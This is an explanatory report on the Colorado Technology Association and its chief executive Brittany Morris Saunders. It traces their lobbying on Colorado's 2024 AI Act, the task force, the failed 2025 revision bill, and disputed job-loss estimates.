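# Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association: public statements on AI regulation, 2024–2026

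## Brittany Morris Saunders, the Colorado Technology Association and the 2024 AI law

Brittany Morris Saunders became president and chief executive of the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group for technology companies, on December 11, 2023. Five months later Colorado passed the first broad US state law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. The law, Senate Bill 24-205, is usually known as the Colorado AI Act. It set off two years of argument, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before companies had to comply. For most of that time Morris Saunders was the association's chief spokesperson on the subject.

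Morris Saunders was speaking for an organisation that helped to rework the act as well as criticising it. In its notice for an *AI Tech Affairs Briefing* (2025), the association told members that it had been working with the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which the legislature set up to recommend changes to the act. In the same notice, it said the act "could stifle innovation and increase compliance burdens". The association later had a place in the working group that proposed a replacement.

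Morris Saunders came to the job from public affairs and economic development. According to BizWest's *Colorado Technology Association appoints new CEO*, her work as senior vice president of the Downtown Denver Partnership, which promotes the city centre, included running public policy. She was then president of Sewald Hanfling, a Denver consulting firm, and after that head of community affairs at Amazon. The association has Amazon people on its policy council and uses Sewald Hanfling as its government affairs consultant.

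It is unclear whether Morris Saunders still held the post in late 2026. In March 2026, she and Loren Furman, who heads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, defended the decision to delay the law in *From pause to progress* (Morris Saunders and Furman, 2026). But in August 2026, the staff list on the Colorado Technology Association's *About* page listed neither Morris Saunders nor anyone else as president or chief executive. The association does not appear to have announced a departure or a successor, and the list may be incomplete.

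### The association and its members

The association dates from 1994, according to Built In's company profile, *Colorado Technology Association*. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for nonprofit business leagues. When it appointed Morris Saunders, it represented more than 300 companies, according to The Business Times' *Colorado Tech Association names new executive*. By July 2026 it represented more than 400, according to its own job description, *Membership Data & Operations Coordinator* (2026). Its August 2026 staff list had only four employees and four outside consultants, which helps to explain why the chief executive did so much of the public speaking.

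A board of directors sets the association's strategy. According to the Colorado Technology Association's *Board of Directors* page, the board represents almost half of the state's technology employees. The list of members is undated and probably old, but it gives a fair idea of the board's makeup. It includes representatives of Oracle, Comcast, Accenture, PwC, several law firms and a bank, along with Jon Nordmark, chief executive of the AI company Iterate.ai. It also includes the chief information officers of the State of Colorado and the City of Denver, so senior government officials sat on the board of a group that lobbied the state government.

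A separate Policy Council handles legislation. Its stated goal, on the Colorado Technology Association's *Advocacy* page, is a regulatory environment that is "pro-business and pro-tech". The council includes people from Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and IBM, and five people for Meta, two of them from an outside firm. Some council members make AI systems and others mostly buy them. Workday sells recruiting software to employers. United Airlines, the drug maker Eli Lilly and the hospital group CommonSpirit Health are large employers that might use such software. The council also has members from a school district and a sheriff's office. The 2024 law gave makers and users different duties, so these members did not necessarily want the same changes to it.

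It is hard to tell from outside how the council settles such differences, since the association's advocacy page has no information on who votes or whether one large member can block a position. The association tracks state bills and gets involved when it expects them to help or hurt the industry. It would be a mistake to treat a statement by Google or Workday as the association's view, or to assume that all members agree with the association.

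Interest groups can declare a position on a bill before the Colorado legislature, such as "amend" if they want it changed or "oppose" if they want it defeated. The association asked for amendments in 2024 and opposed a revision bill in 2025.

The Colorado Technology Association and the Consumer Technology Association, a much larger national group, both call themselves "CTA". Gary Shapiro (2025), the national group's chief executive, wrote to Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, on May 19 of that year to ask for a delay of the law until 2027. The Colorado association also wanted a delay to at least 2027, and Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, quoted Morris Saunders on this. A reader could therefore easily credit the Colorado group with the national group's letter. BizWest once shortened the surname "Morris Saunders" to "Saunders", and The Business Times printed it as "Sanders" in a photo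 caption.

### What the law covered

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024, and the legislature passed it on May 8, according to the bill history in Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Four weeks was quick for a law with few precedents, though Rodriguez had a Connecticut bill to work from. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy, is the clearest guide to the law.

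The main part of the law depended entirely on the term "consequential decision", meaning a decision with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets something important, or on what terms. The law listed eight areas: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

A high-risk AI system was one that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it. An output counted as a substantial factor if it helped someone make the decision and could change the outcome, so a company could not escape the law just by having a person sign off at the end. The definition excluded systems that only performed a narrow procedural task. It also excluded a long list of ordinary tools, including spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, as long as nobody used them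 to make consequential decisions.

The law targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of age, race, disability, sex or another protected characteristic. As Rice and colleagues read it, this covered both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. Polis disliked the inclusion of disparate impact and, when he signed the bill, urged legislators to refocus it on intentional discrimination. Civil rights advocates and federal regulators argued that a law against biased software needs to cover disparate impact. Their view has good support, because software can produce a skewed result without anyone intending it.

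### Reasonable care, and who owed what

The law required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but did not ban such discrimination outright. Rice and colleagues expected this to work as a test of proportion, in which the state would consider the circumstances and industry standards when judging whether a company had done enough. A biased result would not automatically have put a company in breach.

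Because "reasonable care" is vague, the law gave companies that carried out a list of specified duties a rebuttable presumption that they had used it. In court, the attorney general would then have to bring evidence to overturn that presumption.

The list depended on the company's role. A developer builds an AI system, or changes one so substantially that it creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Developers had to give their customers:

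- a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful ones
- a summary of the kinds of data used to train it, and its known limitations
- an account of how they had tested it and what they had done about bias
- whatever else the customer needed to assess the system's impact

Developers also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems they sold and how they managed the risks. If a developer learned that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination, or probably had, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. Companies heavily criticized this reporting duty, arguing that a developer can't easily see what its customers do with a product. That seems right, but the duty applied only after the developer's own tests, or a credible report from a customer, had turned up a problem.

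A deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, had a longer list of duties. It needed a risk management policy and programme, judged partly against a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the system. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, discrimination risks, performance measures and monitoring after launch. The deployer also had to check each year that the system was not discriminating, publish a summary of its systems, and report any discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

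The law did not specify which statistical test for bias deployers should use. Rice and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because New York City had prescribed specific audits for hiring software and critics faulted the metrics. Civil society groups worried that companies would choose a lenient test and declare that they had passed.

Deployers also had duties to individuals. By the time they used a high-risk system in a decision about someone, they had to tell that person, describe the system in plain language and provide contact details. If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to explain the main reasons, including how far the system had contributed and what data it had used. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, and the appeal had to allow for human review where that was technically feasible and in the person's interest.

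A separate rule also applied to systems that were not high-risk. Any business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers, such as a customer service chatbot, had to tell consumers that it was AI unless this was obvious.

### The small-business exemption

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the risk management programme, the impact assessments and the public summary if they did not train the system on their own data. They still had to use reasonable care, give notices and hear appeals.

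Small developers got no such exemption. A ten-person start-up selling tenant-screening software would have faced the same developer duties as Google. This was an obvious weakness in the law for an association whose mission is to speak for "technology companies of all sizes". Some larger organisations, including insurers and banks already subject to comparable rules on algorithms, got relief on other grounds.

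### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a Denver delivery company with 200 employees buys software to rank job applicants. When 300 people apply for a dispatcher's job, the software scores every application, and a recruiter reads the top 20.

Hiring is a consequential decision. The recruiter makes the final choice, but the score determines which applications a person looks at, so it can change the outcome and counts as a substantial factor. The software is a high-risk AI system, its vendor is the developer, and the delivery company is the deployer.

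The vendor would have had to supply the documentation on training data, testing and limitations. The delivery company would have used it to write an impact assessment and told all 300 applicants that software was helping to choose among them. Suppose the applicant in 21st place was rejected because the system misread a date and recorded a two-year gap in employment. The company would have given that applicant the main reasons for the rejection, a chance to correct the date and, in most cases, a review by a person.

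Suppose the company's annual review found that the software discriminated against applicants over 50. The company would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. If it also sent the vendor a credible report, the vendor would have had 90 days to alert the attorney general and its other known customers, who might have the same problem without knowing it.

With 30 employees, the company could have skipped the assessment and the risk programme if it used the software as sold, but it would still have had to send the 300 notices. It would have lost this exemption if it had trained the software on its own hiring records. If it had altered the software enough to create a new risk of bias, it would also have taken on the developer's duties.

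### Enforcement

The rejected applicant could not have sued under this law, because only the attorney general could enforce it. The attorney general could also write rules on details such as what an impact assessment had to contain. Violations counted as deceptive trade practices, with fines of up to $20,000 each, according to *Colorado Legislation Tackles Algorithmic Discrimination in AI*, a summary by the law firm Stinson. If the delivery company had sent no notices and each applicant counted as a separate violation, the maximum fine would have been $6 million.

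Companies did have an affirmative defense, but they had to prove it themselves. A company had to show that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or internal review, and that it followed the NIST framework or another recognised one. This is less generous than a right to cure, which gives a company time to fix a violation before the state can penalise it. The attorney general could bring a case first and leave the company to prove its defense afterwards.

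### Dates

- May 17, 2024: Polis signed SB 24-205.
- February 1, 2026: the law's duties were first due to apply.
- June 30, 2026: this was the new start date after legislators delayed the law, as Xikis, in *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*, records.
- May 14, 2026: with that date still ahead, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

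## April 2024 to February 2025: asking for amendments

At first the association tried to change the bill, not defeat it. Its lobbying firm, Capitol Solutions, registered an "amend" position on April 18, 2024, eight days after Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205. The firm registered opposition to the bill for another client the same day, so the milder position was presumably the association's own choice. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, lists the association's position as "amend" until the end of June.

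The Colorado Chamber of Commerce also took an amend position on the bill. According to its *Technology Alliance Meets During Final Weeks of Session* (2024), the chamber's technology group wanted to turn the bill into a task force, which would have removed every duty the bill placed on companies. An amend position can therefore be a demand for drastic change, and it is unclear how much the Colorado Technology Association wanted to change at this stage.

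### The hearings

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 24. The Colorado Sun, a news site, listed the association among several groups that asked for amendments, along with the attorney general's office, the governor's technology office and the ACLU. Some business groups opposed the bill, including the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce (Modugno, 2024, *SB24-205 Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*). The committee passed the bill 3–2 along party lines.

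Morris Saunders may have spoken at this hearing, but no known record shows it. The Sun did not name the association's witness, and the written testimony in the committee's file includes nothing from Morris Saunders or the association. The file contains a letter from "CTA" opposing the bill, but Douglas Johnson, who signed it, was a vice president of the national Consumer Technology Association.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists the witnesses at the House hearing on May 4. Jon Nordmark of Iterate.ai and Patrick Geselbracht of Slalom Computing represented the association. Both testified "to amend", but the summary doesn't record what they asked for. Of the 17 witnesses, 11 wanted amendments, four opposed the bill, one was neutral and one supported it. Two of the four opponents came from the labour movement, which wanted stronger protections.

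### The letter to Polis

On May 16, the day before Polis signed the bill, the association sent him a letter, which The Colorado Sun (2024) quoted in part. The association complained that legislators had rushed the bill and given companies hardly any chance to test or comment on its provisions. It also objected that the bill's definition of AI could cover all software and that consumers could appeal any decision they disliked. It argued that these appeals would burden companies and discourage developers from doing business in Colorado.

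The Sun did not name a signatory, so the letter is evidence of the association's view but not of anything Morris Saunders personally wrote. The Sun also did not report that the association asked for a veto. It probably would have included such a request, since the same article mentioned speculation that Polis might veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did ask for a veto, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2024).

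The complaint about speed was fair, because legislators adopted nine amendments between April 24 and May 8, and the appeal right that worried the association was a late addition.

The complaint about the definition was weaker, because most of the law's duties applied only to high-risk AI systems. The wording was very broad, and one critic told the Senate committee in writing that even a toaster would count as AI under the bill. But thirteen labour, civil rights and consumer groups later pointed out in their *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter* that the broad term mattered on its own only in the rule that companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

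The association was partly right about appeals. A person could appeal without showing, or even suspecting, discrimination. For example, the Denver delivery company that used software to rank 300 applicants for one dispatcher's job would have rejected 299 people. Nearly all of them could have asked for a human review, which would be a lot of work for one vacancy.

But the right to appeal covered only consequential decisions involving a high-risk system, and the company could refuse an appeal that was not in the person's best interest. An appeal also entitled a job applicant only to a review of the decision, not to the job. The association itself said that consumers won't know whether an algorithm discriminated against them. That was a good reason not to require evidence of discrimination, because hardly anyone could appeal if they had to show it first.

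Consumer advocates complained that the law was not strict enough. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told the Sun that its enforcement was "very weak" and its small-business exemption "way too broad". He still thought it was as good as could be hoped for, since it originated in a model bill written by a human resources software company. That company was Workday, which has a place on the association's policy council. Workday said it had not engaged with Colorado's legislators, but it congratulated Polis on the law one day after the association criticised it.

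### The June promise

Polis had signed the law with reservations. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that about 200 technology executives and investors complained about it to state officials in early June. They included Brad Feld and David Cohen, who had founded the start-up investor Techstars with Polis. On June 13, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez published a letter promising to revise the law before it took effect.

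They promised to focus on the riskiest systems and on the companies that developed them, rather than on small firms using someone else's software. They also wanted to replace proactive disclosure with investigations after the fact, and to let consumers appeal only to the attorney general.

The three officials themselves wrote that Colorado businesses had warned of high compliance costs, which could lead to lost jobs and make it harder to raise capital. They were reporting companies' fears and gave no estimate, so their statement should not count as independent evidence that the law would eliminate jobs. Still, the industry had a political success in getting the law's sponsor and its future enforcer to repeat the warning.

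Dan Caruso, an investor who signed the executives' letter, told the Sun that a grocery store using AI to scan goods at the till could face new reporting requirements. This seems wrong, because adding up a grocery bill is not a consequential decision under the law. Caruso's other worry, that start-ups would see Colorado as a place with extra paperwork, was more plausible.

Scherer objected that the officials had proposed these changes before the task force, which included labour and consumer representatives, had met. Scherer told the Sun that the changes would "completely neuter the law" and that the bill had been largely the industry's work in the first place. The complaint about process seems right, because although the officials promised further consultation, they had already told one side that it would get much of what it wanted.

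### The task force

Rodriguez chaired the task force, which met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists 26 members, including Morris Saunders, Nordmark, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber and Ruthie Barko of TechNet, a national network of technology executives. Scherer, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, and people from the ACLU and the state AFL-CIO were also members.

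The main exchange of proposals took place on December 20. The association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber had an hour to present to a body on which all three had seats, and public-interest groups had the next hour.

Mark Champoux presented for the business groups, with slides titled *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024). The groups also submitted a draft rewrite of the law, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, & Colorado Chamber of Commerce, 2024). These were joint positions, and neither document attributes anything to Morris Saunders. Champoux began with the officials' June letter, and two of the main requests, on appeals and disclosure, came almost directly from it.

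### Narrower definitions

The business groups wanted to define algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing state or federal anti-discrimination law. They argued that the act's phrase, "unlawful differential treatment or impact", was potentially vague. Their definition would have given companies a more familiar test. It might have made little practical difference, since the act already said "unlawful", but anyone harmed in a way that older laws did not clearly cover would have been worse off.

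They also wanted to narrow the definition of "consequential decision". Employment decisions would have covered only hiring, promotion, termination and pay, and housing decisions only buying or renting a primary residence. This would have reduced the legal risk for employers who used software to assign shifts, but also the protection for workers who got bad shifts.

The most important change was to the definition of a high-risk AI system. The draft exempted any system that performed "a preparatory task" for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision. The delivery company could have argued that ranking applications was only preparation for the recruiter's assessment. If that argument had succeeded, the ranking software would have been exempt from the high-risk rules, and the rejected applicants would have lost their notices, explanations and appeals.

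The bill as introduced had contained this exemption, and even some of its opponents disliked the provision. Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of a Denver-area AI company who testified against the bill in April, called it a loophole, since a lender could describe its credit-scoring system as preparation for a loan officer's decision. The objection is strong because companies commonly use such software to prepare decisions that people then approve.

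The draft would also have reduced developers' duty of care. The act covered risks that a developer knew about or could reasonably have foreseen, while the draft covered only known risks from uses that the developer intended and had agreed in its contracts. Protecting vendors from liability for customers' unexpected uses of their products is reasonable, but the change would also have given developers a reason to look less carefully for problems. The draft would have "deemed" a company that complied with the statute's requirements to have used reasonable care, whereas the act let the attorney general present evidence that it had not.

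### Appeals and the right to cure

Champoux proposed replacing the right to appeal to the company with a way to report concerns to the attorney general, who could use the reports to choose what to investigate. Deployers would have saved the cost of reviewing cases one by one. The applicant whom the software rejected after misreading a date would have lost the right to have a person at the company reconsider, and any investigation by the attorney general would have come after the company had hired someone else.

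The business groups also asked legislators to "restore" an opportunity to cure. The introduced bill had included one for a single year, when the attorney general or a district attorney thought it warranted. The final act had only the affirmative defense. A right to cure would have mainly helped companies that made honest mistakes with an unfamiliar law. It makes good sense for violations like a missing notice but works less well for discrimination, since fixing the software does nothing for the people it has already turned away.

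The public-interest groups would have accepted a narrow version. They proposed limiting cures to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that the company could not have discovered through reasonable diligence.

### What companies had to tell the attorney general

One of the two requests about information would have limited when the attorney general could demand a developer's documentation. The act allowed such demands without any suspicion of a violation, while the proposal required reasonable cause to believe that the developer had broken the law. The business groups argued that under other compliance regimes, companies keep records and hand them over when there is something to investigate. The change would have reduced demands on developers for sensitive material, but it would also have ended the attorney general's power to make spot checks.

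The other request was to end mandatory self-reporting of discrimination to the attorney general. The draft seems to have kept a narrower duty for developers to warn their customers. BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies, had also asked in April for an end to self-reporting, arguing that one customer's discriminatory use of a product does not make every other use discriminatory. That is true when the customer is at fault, but a fault in the software probably affects the other customers too.

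Together these changes would have made the attorney general rely heavily on complaints. Without spot checks or self-reports, evidence for reasonable cause would have had to come from customers, whistleblowers or people who suspected that software had treated them unfairly. People in the last group usually see only their own result, and a pattern of bias shows up only across many results.

### A 2027 start

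The business groups wanted to move the effective date from February 2026 to 2027. Champoux listed this under "other proposals", so delay was not yet a leading demand. It would have given companies more time to prepare and legislators another session to amend the law, but consumers would have waited longer for the law's protections.

Weiser had told Privacy Daily (*Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues*, 2025) that the attorney general's office would write its rules only after legislators had made any changes in 2025. Companies might then have had just a few months between the final rules and the deadline, which was a practical reason for waiting.

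The association had not yet decided what to ask for on two important points. Champoux listed the definition of "substantial factor" and the small-business exceptions as subject to further review. The inclusion of the exceptions is surprising because the act had no exemption for small developers.

### The public-interest case

Scherer and Gedye presented for a coalition of public-interest groups. The coalition liked the act's broad coverage, notices, impact assessments and appeals, but thought its central duty, to take care to avoid discrimination, was too weak. Ordinary civil rights law prohibits discrimination even if a company took care to avoid it. The coalition wanted the act to apply the same rule to AI by banning the sale or use of discriminatory systems, and to let consumers and local district attorneys sue.

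The coalition's best argument was that people often don't know a company has used software to judge them, so if a company can decide for itself that its software falls outside the law and need not be disclosed, nobody can challenge that decision. The coalition pointed to New York City's law on hiring software, which covered only tools that effectively replaced or dominated human judgment. Researchers had found that companies almost totally ignored the law. This was good evidence against a narrower definition of "substantial factor", although the coalition acknowledged that weak enforcement had also contributed.

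The coalition also warned that many of the provisions the industry disliked were already compromises, and gave the trade secret exemption as an example. An early version of the bill had let companies withhold anything "confidential or proprietary". Public-interest groups refused to accept this, and the final act protected only trade secrets. The business groups' December draft restored the "confidential or proprietary" wording. The coalition said that if legislators reopened the issue, it would push to remove the exemption completely.

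### The February 2025 report

In its February report, the task force sorted the proposed changes into four groups by level of agreement and did not choose between the two sides.

The first group, on which there was apparent consensus, contained only "a handful of relatively minor" changes, which the task force did not identify. The second group, on which agreement seemed achievable with more time, included a clearer definition of consequential decisions, the lists of exemptions, the documents developers give to deployers, and the timing of impact assessments.

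The third group of changes depended on a wider bargain. The definition of algorithmic discrimination was tied to the dispute over what companies had to do to prevent it. Public-interest groups might accept less reporting to the attorney general, but perhaps only if consumers got better disclosures.

The fourth group was for firm disagreements:

- the definition of "substantial factor"
- the duty of care, including whether to have one at all
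- whether to keep, shrink or expand the small-business exemption
- whether to include a right to cure
- the trade secret exemptions
- the consumer's right to appeal
- the scope of the attorney general's rule-making, and potentially the law's start date

In a January 30 draft of the Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025), trade secrets, rule-making and the start date were still among the issues where agreement looked achievable. The members met for the last time the next day. According to Byte Back, a newsletter, industry advocates argued that disclosure could expose proprietary information to competitors and foreign adversaries, while public-interest members replied that they only wanted enough transparency to check for compliance. The final report listed all three issues as firm disagreements. The task force made no substantive recommendations on them and urged the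 two sides to keep talking.

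## May to August 2025: opposing the revision bill and asking for delay

In spring 2025 the association went from asking for amendments to opposing a bill outright. After the task force failed to settle the main disputes, Rodriguez drafted SB 25-318, which would have eased the Colorado AI Act in several ways that business groups had requested in December. Rodriguez introduced it on April 28, nine days before the session ended. The association's lobbyists registered their opposition on April 30, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025).

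### What the bill offered

As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) dropped the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It defined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, as the business groups had proposed. People could appeal a decision only if it rested on wrong data or unlawful information, and they could not appeal a "competitive" decision, such as when someone else had already got the job.

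Most duties would have started on January 1, 2027, instead of February 1, 2026. Companies would have had to start notifying individuals in May 2026, but the attorney general could not have enforced the law until 2027.

The bill would have given smaller companies more relief. It raised the threshold for the small-deployer exemption from 50 employees to 500 for 2027, then lowered it to 250 in April 2028 and 100 in April 2029. It also excused some start-up developers from much of their paperwork, which the 2024 law did not do.

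Employers that used AI only to recruit outside candidates would have gotten the most generous terms. For example, the 200-employee Denver delivery company that uses software to rank job applicants would have owed its 300 applicants no notices or explanations until April 2030, as long as it used the software as intended, did not let it learn from company data, and shared any impact assessment the vendor had supplied.

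But the bill would also have added requirements. Impact assessments would have had to cover accessibility, labour law, privacy and deceptive trade practices as well as discrimination. Notices would have had to name the software and its developer, and explain which personal traits the software evaluated and how. A business that modified a system used for consequential decisions would have counted as a developer even if the change created no new risk of bias.

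Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor who sat on the task force, told The Colorado Sun (2025) that the bill seemed to address all of the business side's concerns. But Bryan Leach, chief executive of the Denver shopping-app company Ibotta, told the Sun that it "substantially heightens the costs and administrative burdens on small businesses". His claim seems wrong for the first few years, when most small deployers would have had fewer duties than under the 2024 law. It is more plausible after 2029 for a company with 150 employees, which might have had to write a longer assessment.

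### The hearing of May 5

Rodriguez had mostly given up on the bill by the time the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee heard it. He handed out an amendment that would have replaced the whole text. According to The Colorado Sun (2025), he now planned only to delay the start date from February 1 to April 14, 2026.

The association had therefore declared its opposition to the bill as introduced, with all its concessions, and not to the ten-week delay. It had both versions to consider at the hearing. There was good reason to dislike the shorter one, because April 14 fell in the middle of the 2026 session and the law could have taken effect before legislators finished revising it.

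The association sent four of the nine witnesses, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). Morris Saunders spoke first. "We remain the only state in the country with this type of legislation", she told the committee, adding that similar bills elsewhere had stalled or been vetoed. She called this a big concern for Colorado's competitiveness and an even bigger one for technical implementation. She asked legislators to move the law's start date to the end of 2026.

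The Sun's account doesn't include any technical problem that Morris Saunders identified. Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association did identify one, arguing that banks would have to notify a customer whenever fraud software blocked a card payment, because the bill's exemption for such software did not apply to consequential decisions. The wording allows that reading. The bill also protected a company's ability to prevent fraud, but it is unclear whether this would have excused a bank from sending the notices.

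Rodriguez then asked Morris Saunders, "Is this bill an improvement in the direction we're going?" She said the association had put that question to its board and did not take an opposed position lightly. If the board had thought the bill was better, she said, the association would have taken an amend position.

The answer made clear who had decided, but it did not explain why the board thought the bill was no better than the existing law. On appeals, self-reporting and the definition of discrimination, the bill was closer to what the association had asked for in December. The board may have thought that the new assessments and notices outweighed those gains, or that a full year's delay was better than a flawed compromise.

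Many of the association's members took a milder position. FastDemocracy lists Google, Amazon, Salesforce, United Airlines and CommonSpirit as seeking amendments, and all five have people on the association's policy council. TechNet and the Colorado Chamber, the association's partners in December, also sought amendments. This difference shows that the association was not simply repeating its biggest members' position.

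### The vote and the "90%" reply

Before the final vote, Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, proposed delaying the law until January 1, 2027, almost exactly what Morris Saunders had requested. The committee rejected the proposal 4–3. Rodriguez then asked the committee to kill the bill, and it did, 5–2.

In the short run, this was worse for the association than either version of the bill, because the 2024 law and its February start date remained unchanged. According to the Sun, the association's opposition appeared to change Rodriguez's mind about going ahead with the ten-week delay, though he also said neither side was happy with the bill.

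Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, told the committee that labour and consumer groups had given industry "90% of what they wanted", but that this had failed because technology companies could not agree among themselves. Nobody seems to have calculated the 90% figure, which also leaves out the duties that the bill added. But Matt Scherer, the consumer advocate who sat on the task force, also thought industry had got nearly all the changes it wanted. The lobbying records support Forseth's claim about disagreement, and the insurer Cigna supported the bill.

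### Was Colorado the only state?

Morris Saunders was right that no other state had a law like Colorado's. The Connecticut bill that Rodriguez had used as a model stalled in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. Ruthie Barko of TechNet told the committee that six other states had stalled such legislation, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* (2025).

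Her claim was about broad laws of this type. Much narrower AI rules already existed elsewhere. Utah had a disclosure law, which the law firm Manatt contrasts with Colorado's in *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI*, and New York City had rules on hiring software. A company that followed those rules would still have had much more to do to comply with Colorado's law.

Being the only state with such a law does impose a cost, because a company selling nationally may have to build a separate process for Colorado. It is weaker evidence that the law was a mistake. Other states' bills failed partly because governors feared the same economic harm, so those failures show that many shared the fear but don't show whether it was correct.

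### Jobs and innovation

According to The Sum & Substance, business leaders said Colorado's technology sector accounted for $106 billion of the state's economic output and 10% of its jobs. These figures show what was at stake if companies left, but they don't help predict how many would leave because of this law.

The most detailed prediction came out on August 20, more than three months after Morris Saunders's testimony. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) estimated that Colorado could have as many as 30,359 fewer jobs in 2030 because of the law's effect on developers and the wider technology sector. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank, published the report, and the web version names no funder.

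They had no data on the Colorado law, which had not taken effect. They relied instead on a study of venture capital in Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and built up the estimate in three steps:

- The study found at least a 17% drop in weekly venture deals. Applying this to the expected growth of venture investment in Colorado gave 328 fewer jobs in 2030.
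- It also found a 39.6% drop in the money raised per deal. Using this figure instead gave 764 fewer jobs.
- Young and colleagues then assumed that the technology sector's entire contribution to Colorado's economic growth would fall by about 40%. This gave 30,359 fewer jobs.

Nearly all of the headline figure comes from the third step, which there is little reason to believe. Large companies such as Google and Oracle do not depend on venture capital, so a fall in funding for start-ups would not cut their growth by the same percentage. GDPR also applies to almost any business that handles personal data, while most of the Colorado law's duties concerned eight kinds of decisions, so even 764 could be too high.

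A separate estimate of roughly 40,000 lost jobs among users of AI has a similar problem. It assumes the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, including health care and finance. Young and colleagues called this assumption "highly conservative", but one of their reasons for choosing it was a lack of data. When they looked only at the cost of complying in human resources departments, across all industries, they estimated fewer than 1,500 lost jobs. They also mostly left out effects on consumers, so their estimates don't include any benefit from preventing discrimination.

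The 30,000 figure was still being repeated after the debate ended. In June 2026, the Colorado Sun opinion article *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* cited it and blamed the law for helping to start a "tech-exodus".

It is hard to find a company that clearly left because of the law. The best-known candidate is Palantir, a data analysis company that announced in February 2026 that it was moving its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Rutledge (2026), in *Colorado Regulatory Climate Draws Scrutiny After Palantir Relocates Headquarters to Florida*, attributed the move to the AI law and quoted Palantir's annual report. But the quoted passage only describes the law and its similarity to the EU's AI Act, and gives no reason for the move.

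Wider counts of departures don't settle the matter either. The Colorado Chamber Foundation found a net loss of 34 public company headquarters since 2022, according to Colorado Politics' *Fate of new AI regulation bill in Colorado* (2026). That period began two years before the law passed, and companies move for many reasons. Another count, which PYMNTS attributed to a Colorado chamber of commerce report, included 98 companies that had relocated or that Colorado had tried and failed to attract since 2019. Polis disputed that there was a decline and said "far more" companies were arriving than leaving.

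The association's argument is still plausible for start-ups, whose founders can easily set up in another state and may not have a lawyer to tell them whether the law applies. But the evidence supports only concern about investment, not a forecast of tens of thousands of lost jobs.

### The campaign for 2027

Like the association, several prominent elected officials asked for more time. Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, called SB 25-318 "inadequate" in his written testimony, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025), and recommended a one-year delay. He argued that costly impact assessments made more sense for developers than for deployers, and warned of a competitive disadvantage for the state. On May 5, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027.

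On the night of May 6, Representative William Lindstedt tried to attach that delay to an unrelated bill in the House. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the AI law with Rodriguez, kept talking and offering amendments until midnight, when the bill missed its deadline and died. She predicted that if companies got more time, they would try to repeal the law, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025).

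Morris Saunders kept pressing for delay after the session. In a statement quoted in *Tech industry outcry stalls Colorado’s AI law* (Richard, 2025), she said the association was focused on moving the date to "at least 2027" to allow time to address its "serious concerns". Titone replied in the same story that the industry was more interested in making the law "go away altogether".

Titone's suspicion was reasonable, since the association had just opposed a bill that would have removed much of what it disliked in the 2024 law. But Morris Saunders publicly asked for a delay, not a repeal, and the association resumed seeking amendments in August. Titone also grouped together companies that wanted different things. Kelly Kinnebrew, a Boulder start-up founder who had testified against the 2024 law, told Richard that SB 25-318 contained "important improvements" for start-ups.

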